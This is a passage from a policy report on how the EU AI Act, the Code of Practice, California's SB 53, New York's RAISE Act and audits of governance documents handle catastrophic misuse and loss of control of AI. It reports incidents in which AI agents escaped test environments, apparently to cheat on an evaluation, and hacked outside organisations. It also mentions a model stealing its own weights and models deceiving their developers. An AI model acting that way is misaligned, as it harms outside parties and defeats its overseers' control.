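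For each risk, a company works out how a disaster might happen, tests the model, estimates the danger and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the two main documents to ones companies already produced. It likens the Framework to a voluntary safety policy and the Model Report, which applies the Framework to one model, to a model card.

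Companies still choose their own limits, so the Code only partly answers the complaint that they judge their own safety. But they have to justify those limits to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and give it an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches their next risk tier. A signatory has to reassess its Framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on its safety, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

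According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report that their model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models, so it covers a model that tries to steal its own weights as well as an employee who tries to steal them.

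OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey Article 55 for any model in the systemic-risk class.

Parts of the Code remain unclear. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes overseeing a risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the controls work, and provides a checklist for dividing these jobs.

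### California's failed bill

While the EU was completing its Act, California came close to enacting a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill called catastrophe "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

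Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The shutdown rule directly addressed loss of control. The engineers in the first section's example, whose system copied itself to rented machines, would have broken the law if they had trained it without a way to stop the copies they controlled.

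OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous.

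Newsom had a point that size is at best a rough guide to danger, as the EU's problem with small models taught by large ones also suggests. But his objection was at least as good a reason for a wider law as for a veto. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

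| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Much the same as California |
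| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents | Much the same as California, with a new state office to oversee developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
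| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to harm on that scale in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The first is misuse, and the third is loss of control. The rule on cyberattacks is narrower than the EU's because it requires the model to act largely on its own. An attack on a hospital might fall outside it if a skilled criminal closely supervised the model.

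The law mainly turns a company's voluntary promises into duties. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. It can change the framework, but must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore still have withdrawn its promise to pause, as long as it explained why. The legislature did not set a maximum level of risk or require anyone to stop.

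SB 53 goes further on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must consider the risk that such a model will get around the developer's oversight, and they must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This matters for loss of control because an AI company may use its most capable model for months before any customer does.

The duty to report incidents is weaker. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent escaped and broke into another company's servers, the escape alone would not require a report.

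### Attempts at federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, and the technology industry has asked Congress to use that power. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

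The executive order left both laws in place, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later, and in May 2026 OpenAI was still writing its Frontier Governance Framework to match California's requirements. But companies planning several years ahead have to allow for the possibility that Congress will replace the state rules with weaker or stronger ones.

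### Two escapes before the EU's powers began

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. The two models involved, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol, were apparently trying to cheat on the evaluation.

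Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. This incident was separate from Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during testing by Britain's safety institute. None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, but in each one an AI system did something its operators had not intended and did not stop in time to protect outsiders.

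By 1 August, the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, have a model recalled and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

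The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to developers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office had also opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's drafters had asked for a year earlier.

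In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her saying that the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

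### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the Act may not cover either escape, because both happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Another article of the Act excludes the same activities from its scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for a model that escapes before release, regardless of how much damage it does.

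The European Commission has some good arguments that the duties apply before a model's release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and that word would have little purpose if the duties began only at release. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its first large training run and expects developers to assess risks continuously from then on. Signatories to the Code accepted the same principle. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

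The texts can be reconciled if the duties apply to the earlier development of any model that a company eventually sells in the EU. Both the exclusion and the word "development" would then have a purpose. But the AI Office might have to wait for a model's release before it could act on an earlier escape, and it could never act on a model that the company didn't release.

Much may therefore depend on which models escaped. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exclusion for models not yet on the market does not obviously apply to it, even though OpenAI was testing it at the time. The Commission could also argue that a company's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses purely internally, but not for those with systemic risk. The argument about internal use looks weaker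 for the July incidents than for ordinary work, because testing a model is harder to describe as use than relying on it every day as a coding assistant.

A further difficulty is that the Commission could not yet fine anyone when the agents escaped, although the duties already applied. Its guidelines refer to fining companies that are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. To penalize either company, the Commission may have to show that the failures behind the escapes, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after that date.

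The dispute matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals and terrorists usually get access to a model after its release, when the Act clearly applies. A model can get out of control as soon as somebody gives it tools and a task, and so far this has happened mainly in tests. A broad research exclusion would therefore leave most of the law on misuse intact, but the law on loss of control would no longer apply in many of the settings where it is most likely to be needed.

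### Staff and formal cases

On the day the powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that would use those powers had 36 people, according to Stan. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total for work on the Act. They suggested copying Britain's safety institute, which recruits from leading AI companies, pays far more than most government jobs and hires quickly.

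Thirty-six people could probably handle 5 to 15 companies if most of the companies cooperated. They would have more trouble with a contested case against a company that employs large teams of lawyers and understands its own models much better than they do.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

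### How far the two risks have moved in law

The table applies the five levels of coverage to each law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models on the market | Subject to a duty | Subject to a duty |
| EU AI Act, models still under test | Disputed | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Subject to a duty | Subject to a duty |
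| New York, RAISE Act | Named; subject to a duty from January 2027 | Named; subject to a duty from January 2027 |

SB 1047 has no row because it never became law. The EU's duty is the stronger of the two in force because Article 55 requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, while California mostly requires them to disclose their methods and follow them. Neither risk had reached the top level, "enforced". The Commission can penalize developers but had not done so over either risk, and a request for information does not count as a penalty.

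In early 2023, loss of control was covered less than catastrophic misuse. If the Commission opens its cases and wins them, loss of control may reach the top level as a duty on AI developers before misuse does.

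## What audits of AI governance documents show

The grades in the last table come from a close reading of a few important laws. Other researchers have counted how often each AI risk comes up in much larger sets of documents. In US federal documents, AI that pursues its own goals is mentioned as rarely as AI's harm to the environment. But in an audit of 21 prominent laws, company policies and declarations, "alignment and control" was the best-covered area. The two results are compatible because the auditors read different documents and scored them differently.

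### How an audit works

An auditor picks a set of documents and a list of risks, then scores each document on each risk. One person can make the 609 judgments needed to score 21 documents on 29 risks, but scoring 684 documents on 24 risks takes 16,416 judgments, so researchers have a language model do most of the reading.

An audit can only check documents for the risks on its list. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes its risk categories from company policies and from government policies in the EU, the United States and China. These categories work well for comparing governments, but they cannot reveal a risk that all of those policies leave out. To find such a risk, an auditor needs a list from another source, usually research.

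The scale matters too. If a single mention earns a point, Boris Johnson's joke about terminators would have earned one for loss of control.

### Risks that researchers list

The list behind the federal count comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which extracted each risk from papers and reports that classify AI risks and sorted the results into seven domains, divided into subdomains such as "environmental harm". MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the 43 documents in the first version covered 34 percent of the 23 subdomains on average. The most complete document covered 70 percent, and nearly a quarter covered less than 20 percent.

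The March 2026 version draws on 74 documents and adds a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The documents cover an average of about 8 of the 24 subdomains, nearly the same as before.

The 34 percent figure measures how complete researchers' own lists are, not the share of AI risks that governments cover, because most of the documents are academic papers. A list may be short because the document's topic is narrow. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents about a single category of risk, so even a long report on AI and biological weapons would not count.

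The repository is still useful for the years before 2023 because it dates each document. The subdomain closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", appears in 11 of the 16 documents from before 2023 and in 24 of the 56 later ones that list usable risks. The subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 9 of the 16 and 34 of the 56. The sample is small and far from random, but it gives no sign that researchers discovered loss of control in 2023. A smaller share of the later documents includes it, perhaps because many of them deal with the everyday harms of chatbots.

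### A count of 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied the 24 subdomains to 684 US federal documents, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University, and had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

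An Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored every document on a three-point scale. A document gets 1 if it does not mention the risk and 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without describing any specific measures. It gets 3, or "good coverage", if it sets out clear measures and procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. Hung and colleagues turn these scores into two measures:

Breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all documents

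Depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

The risk of AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38 of the 684 federal documents, a breadth of 5.6 percent. Ten of those 38 have good coverage of it, a depth of 26.3 percent. This means 1.5 percent of all the documents set out real measures against the risk.

The table gives both measures for selected subdomains. For comparison, its second column shows how many of the research documents collected by Slattery and colleagues include each subdomain.

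| Subdomain | Research documents | Federal documents that mention it (breadth) | With good coverage (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (22.0%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (36.7%) | 41 (16.3%) |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (32.5%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 60% | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (42.9%) |
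| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (42.5%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (26.3%) |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (5.6%) | 2 (5.3%) |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 36 (5.3%) | 7 (19.4%) |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 (1.3%) | 1 (11.1%) |
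| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0 | 0 |

Of the risks in the table, federal officials and legislators write most often about attacks on AI systems and about competition, including the race with other countries. Weapons and cyberattacks come up about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and documents that mention them are also more likely to propose something specific. Environmental harm comes up in as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, but a fifth as many set out measures against it.

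Power centralization gets far less attention in federal documents than in research. About two in five research documents include it, but only 21 federal documents mention it and only one covers it well. Some gap is likely for nearly every risk, because researchers who classify risks try to list many of them, while a bill usually has one subject.

Depth is an unstable measure for rare risks. One more document with good coverage of multi-agent risks would nearly double that subdomain's depth, from 1 in 9 to 2 in 10. Even for common risks, depth stays below 50 percent, so most documents that mention a risk devote no more than a few sentences to it. Hung and colleagues suggest that some of this brevity may be deliberate, to keep rules flexible, and that some may be symbolic, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell which from the length of a passage.

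### Problems with the categories and labels

The subdomains do not exactly match loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The one on AI pursuing its own goals includes misbehavior that engineers could easily correct. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers self-copying and deception as well as weapons development, whether a criminal or the AI system itself is to blame, so the figure of 38 may understate coverage of loss of control. Because a document can count under both headings, between 123 and 161 federal documents mention at least one of them.

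The misuse subdomain covers more than catastrophic misuse. It includes ordinary malware and autonomous weapons, which the government may be developing for its own armed forces, so some of the 112 documents may have nothing to do with terrorists or criminals causing mass harm.

The appendix to the federal study also mistakenly swaps the description of weapons and cyberattacks with that of "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The table above assigns the counts by name. If they belong to the descriptions instead, weapons and cyberattacks appear in 160 documents, 62 of them with good coverage. This is a real possibility, because only 20 percent of the documents counted under fraud mention the finance and insurance sector, which seems low for a crime that is mostly about money. Either way, misuse appears about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, or more.

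The model's scores may also be wrong. Before using Claude, researchers compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the scoring project, warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses governance language. In notes on an older version of its *AI Governance Map*, the team said the model had misunderstood the "governance failure" subdomain so badly that the subdomain's ranking was unusable. The scoring rules in the federal study address this error, but the Initiative says a systematic check of the model's accuracy was still under way in 2026.

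Such errors distort the counts for rare risks the most. If the model wrongly recorded a mention of AI pursuing its own goals in 3 percent of the documents that have none, about 20 of the 38 mentions would be false. The same error rate would matter much less for a risk with 332 mentions.

### What the federal count leaves out

AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to AI but are not about it. The count therefore leaves out most of the older law on biological weapons and computer crime, which had already brought misuse to the top level of coverage in many countries before 2023. There is little comparable older law on loss of control, so the count understates the coverage of misuse more, and the real gap between the two is probably wider than the table shows.

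The count also excludes everything that is not federal. It omits California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, the two laws that already impose duties on developers over both risks, as well as the companies' safety frameworks. An American company can therefore have legal duties in California and the EU even if the federal score is low.

The study gives every document in its federal set equal weight, regardless of its size or whether it became law. For example, a section of a flood-monitoring bill that mentions AI as a possible research priority for a National Weather Service fellowship counts as much as a major executive order. Enacted laws are fairly scarce. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) analyzed 147 that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of defense authorization acts.

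### Twenty-one prominent instruments

Franklin (2026), in the April post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing documents individually for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI. The 21 documents include the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration, NIST's risk framework and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Franklin scored each against 29 risks.

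An instrument gets 0 if it does not address a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or similar mechanisms back those provisions. Language in a preamble earns 1 at most. The average score was 0.64, below the score for a mention.

Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight areas. Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, followed by governance and institutional risks at 0.85 and security and conflict at 0.73. Economic risks came last, at 0.30. Of the 168 scores, one for each instrument in each area, 58 percent were 0 and 2 percent were 3. Nearly all the scores of 3 went to the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms.

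The voluntary company frameworks scored higher than the AI Act on the risks those frameworks were written for. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on both alignment and security, while the Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. The Act's low security score may partly reflect the rule about preambles, because the Act mentions weapons in a recital and leaves the details to the Code of Practice.

The scores are one person's judgments. Franklin published the reasoning and relevant excerpts for each score and invited corrections, which makes the audit easier to check than most. But a second reader might well draw the line between a mention and a provision elsewhere, and a different set of 21 instruments would give a different average.

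### Why control ranks first in one audit and near the bottom in the other

In the federal count, AI pursuing its own goals ties for 17th of 24 subdomains by number of mentions, far below the rank of alignment and control in Franklin's audit. The difference comes mainly from the choice of documents. Franklin's audit covers instruments selected for their relevance to frontier AI, most of which were written with advanced models in mind and several of which specifically address dangerous capabilities. The federal documents range from military procurement to flood forecasting, subjects that rarely call for discussion of a system that escapes control.

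The company frameworks only partly explain why alignment and control ranks so high. Without Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which both scored 2.3 in that category, its average falls from 1.04 to 0.91 but still ranks first. The average for security and conflict falls further, from 0.73 to 0.56. Among these 21 instruments, coverage of misuse therefore depends more on voluntary company policies than coverage of control does.

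The categories also differ in breadth. In the alignment and control area, an instrument can earn points for general safety testing, while the federal subdomain covers AI systems acting against human goals. Some of the narrower risks in Franklin's list scored very low. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, had almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. The area's high average hides this gap, though deceptive alignment is one of the main concerns about loss of control.

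The audits also differ in how much each new document can change the result. Suppose Congress passed a strict law requiring every frontier developer to prevent loss of control. Breadth, the share of federal documents mentioning AI pursuing its own goals, would rise from 5.6 percent (38 of 684) to 5.7 percent (39 of 685). If the same law became a 22nd instrument in Franklin's audit and scored 3 for alignment and control, that average would rise from 1.04 to 1.13. If members of Congress instead introduced 50 bills that mentioned the risk and all of them failed, breadth would rise to 12 percent, although developers would have no new obligations.

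Both audits find shallow coverage. An average of 1.04 means that even the best-covered area gets little more than a mention from a typical instrument, and the federal documents also have low depth. Both audits also rank economic harms near the bottom. Franklin and Hung and colleagues give similar explanations for this, arguing that risks get more attention when existing tools or legal categories suit them, and less when nobody is clearly responsible. That is plausible, but neither set of scores can be used to test it, because the auditors recorded what the documents contain but not why people wrote them that way.

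### What each measure says about being "covered"

The audits use "coverage" more loosely than the five-level scale in the first section does. The table shows roughly how their measures correspond to the scale.

| Measure | Level it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research documents that include a risk | None | Whether any government or company has taken it up |
| Breadth | Named | Whether the document contains any measures or has any legal force |
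| Depth | Often beyond named | Whether the measures are proposed, voluntary or binding |
| Franklin's score of 2 | Often beyond named | Whether anyone must follow the provisions |
| Franklin's score of 3 | Usually subject to a duty | Whether an authority has ever used its powers |

None of the measures can establish the top level, "enforced". An auditor who reads only the text of a law can see that it provides for fines but not whether anyone has paid one. The European Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models in April 2026, when Franklin published the scores.

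Ten of the federal documents go beyond the lowest level of coverage and describe actual measures to address AI pursuing its own goals. None does so for AI welfare, and power centralization and multi-agent risks each get good coverage in only one document. How much this thin coverage matters depends partly on how serious the risks are, which experts have assessed separately.

### No audit by year

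The federal study pools documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It found that 5.6 percent of them mention AI pursuing its own goals, but that share could have risen, stayed level or fallen after 2023. Franklin's audit covers a single point in time. No published audit of governance documents appears to report results by year, so the audits cannot show whether coverage of either risk grew after 2023.

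The closest data to a yearly series come from company annual reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 2.8 percent of them mentioned a risk from AI in 2020, 9.8 percent in 2023, 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. Attention to AI risk clearly rose quickly among these companies, with the biggest jump after the Bletchley summit. But a report that warns of chatbot errors counts the same as one that warns of losing control of AI, and annual reports don't impose duties on anyone.

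Hung and colleagues used each document's date to decide whether to include it, so it would be fairly easy to sort the 38 mentions of AI pursuing its own goals by year and compare each year's total with the number of federal documents from that year. The count should separate laws from bills, because a surge of failed proposals after 2023 would otherwise look like a surge of new rules.

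## What drove the shift

The audits record only what documents contain, so they cannot explain why governments took up loss of control and catastrophic misuse in 2023 after years of warnings. Governments did so without the kind of disaster that often leads to new safety rules. When 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, no AI system was known to have escaped its developer's control, and nobody had used one to kill people on a large scale.

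Six other causes are plausible: a visible jump in what AI could do, warnings from eminent people, a funded research community, a fit with the work of existing security departments, the availability of tests, and the interests of AI companies. All six were present in Britain in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. By comparison, job loss and disinformation worried many people in the same months, but neither got its own summit or testing institute.

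### Two theories of attention

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that new policy usually needs a problem that people recognize, a workable proposal and politicians who are willing to act. These develop largely independently. When they coincide, a policy window opens, and the proposal's supporters, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have a short time to get it adopted. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) applies the theory to age ratings for songs. The problem is that children can hear explicit lyrics, the proposal is a rating system, and the political will comes from Europe's recent interest in child safety online. If Kingdon's theory fits AI, the risks that gained institutions in 2023 should be those that already had workable proposals.

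A leader securitizes an issue by persuading an audience that it threatens the survival of a country, or of humanity, and that the threat justifies measures they would not normally accept. The threat need not be real, as long as the audience believes in it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes this kind of securitization from a milder form, in which officials treat a danger as a risk to manage with precautions and regulation.

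The milder form describes 2023 better. Governments signed a declaration, set up testing teams and, in the United States, required companies to report. If they had really believed in an imminent threat to humanity, they might have banned large training runs or taken over the laboratories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines face similar reporting duties without anyone invoking national survival. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues are more critical of officials, who said that humanity had reached a turning point and then produced voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes that were "vastly out of sync" with the problem they had described.

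### A shock that many risks shared

ChatGPT gave ministers, journalists and voters direct experience of an advanced model. Unlike the systems they had read about before, which recommended videos or played board games, it could do many kinds of intellectual work. Anyone who had watched it write code and explain chemistry could more easily imagine a successor that helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developers' control.

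The change in Britain's response after ChatGPT's release is the best evidence that the release mattered. In 2021 ministers wrote that they took the risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, but very little followed. In 2023 the same party was in power and still wanted light regulation, yet it organized an international summit within a year of the release. However, the prime minister had also changed. Ritchie and colleagues quote Rishi Sunak's wish to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and a different leader might have used the moment to promote British software companies.

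The shock drew at least as much attention to other risks. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and judged that 74 were really about it. Three researchers (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided up the articles and classified each one's main argument as being about a short-term risk (concrete problems such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential dangers) or no risk.

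The coders put 31 articles in the short-term group, 11 in the long-term group and 32 in neither. The number of articles rose sharply from early 2023. Articles on short-term risks increased the most, while those on long-term risks increased only modestly. The sample is small and from one country, and because the articles were divided among the coders, the study doesn't measure how often they would have agreed. The two groups also don't match the two risks in this report, since a coder could have called an AI-assisted cyberattack either concrete or hypothetical. Still, if governments had simply followed Swedish opinion pages, they would have focused on bias and jobs.

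It is easier to see how a program that writes fluent text could threaten copywriters and honest elections than how it could threaten human control. The shock therefore explains why governments acted in 2023 better than it explains which risks they chose. Disinformation did get some coverage. Sweden's new media agency is responsible for teaching people about AI and disinformation, and the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation. Job loss got less coverage, so it makes a cleaner comparison with loss of control.

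### Warnings from people who were hard to dismiss

A minister who talked about losing control of AI in 2021 risked sounding sensational, but by June 2023 the same minister could quote Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the three leading AI companies. The order of events fits this explanation. The British white paper treated artificial general intelligence as an improbable risk in March, the three executives met Sunak in May, and he announced the summit in June.

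*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), a policy analysis that emphasizes the role of ideas, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung also suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a separate kind of power. This account is consistent with the official documents, in which the language changed before much else did. But a researcher who looks for the influence of ideas will probably find some, and a study of one government cannot show whether the same warnings would have worked without Sunak's ambitions or the money already set aside for a taskforce.

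Earlier warnings also had impressive signatories but achieved much less. Thousands of people signed the open letters on safe AI and on autonomous weapons, while the extinction statement came out with only about 350 signatories. The statement had more effect because its signatories included the people building the most advanced systems, at a time when the public could see what those systems did.

Sweden also had eminent voices, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter calling for a pause and sometimes appears in the Swedish media as an expert. But Bruinsma and colleagues found only eleven articles whose main argument concerned long-term risk, and none was by a politician or a non-governmental organization. Academics wrote eight of them, including four by a single mathematician, and no computer scientist wrote any. (The study's totals for some types of author do not quite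 add up, but this does not affect the figures for these eleven articles.) Academics in Sweden got into the newspapers without winning over politicians, whereas the company heads in London met the prime minister.

The pause letter and the statement that the leading company heads signed both had famous signatories. The pause letter also raised automation and propaganda, which the statement did not mention, and the summit set both subjects aside. This suggests that the company heads' support mattered more than fame or the number of signatures, though two letters are not much evidence.

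This explanation holds whether or not the warnings were right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI, that capable AI agents would seek power. It maintains that so much official concern needs a correspondingly strong argument to support it. Ministers in 2023 could hardly judge the power-seeking argument themselves, but they could judge the credibility of the people making it.

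### People and proposals, paid for in advance

Officials in a hurry tend to hire people who already know a subject and to adopt existing proposals. In 2023 many of those people belonged to a community that philanthropists had been funding for years. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to an institute founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and describe it as an elite-led project rather than a mass movement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four of the activities that sustain the community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Through these activities, a student worried about AI could find a job in a company, university or policy organization.

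In October 2023 Politico investigated the community's reach in the United States in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article centered on Open Philanthropy, a funder that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The table lists some of the grants.

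| Recipient | Grant | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | A think tank on technology and security |
| Horizon Institute | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Salaries of policy fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Support for the group that organized the extinction statement |
| RAND | $15.5 million in April and May 2023 | Research on advanced AI and biosecurity |

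More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. In Britain, according to the same investigation, researchers connected with effective altruism largely dominated the government's work on advanced AI. The network also affects the evidence in this report, since CSET runs the AGORA archive that supplied the federal documents for the audit.

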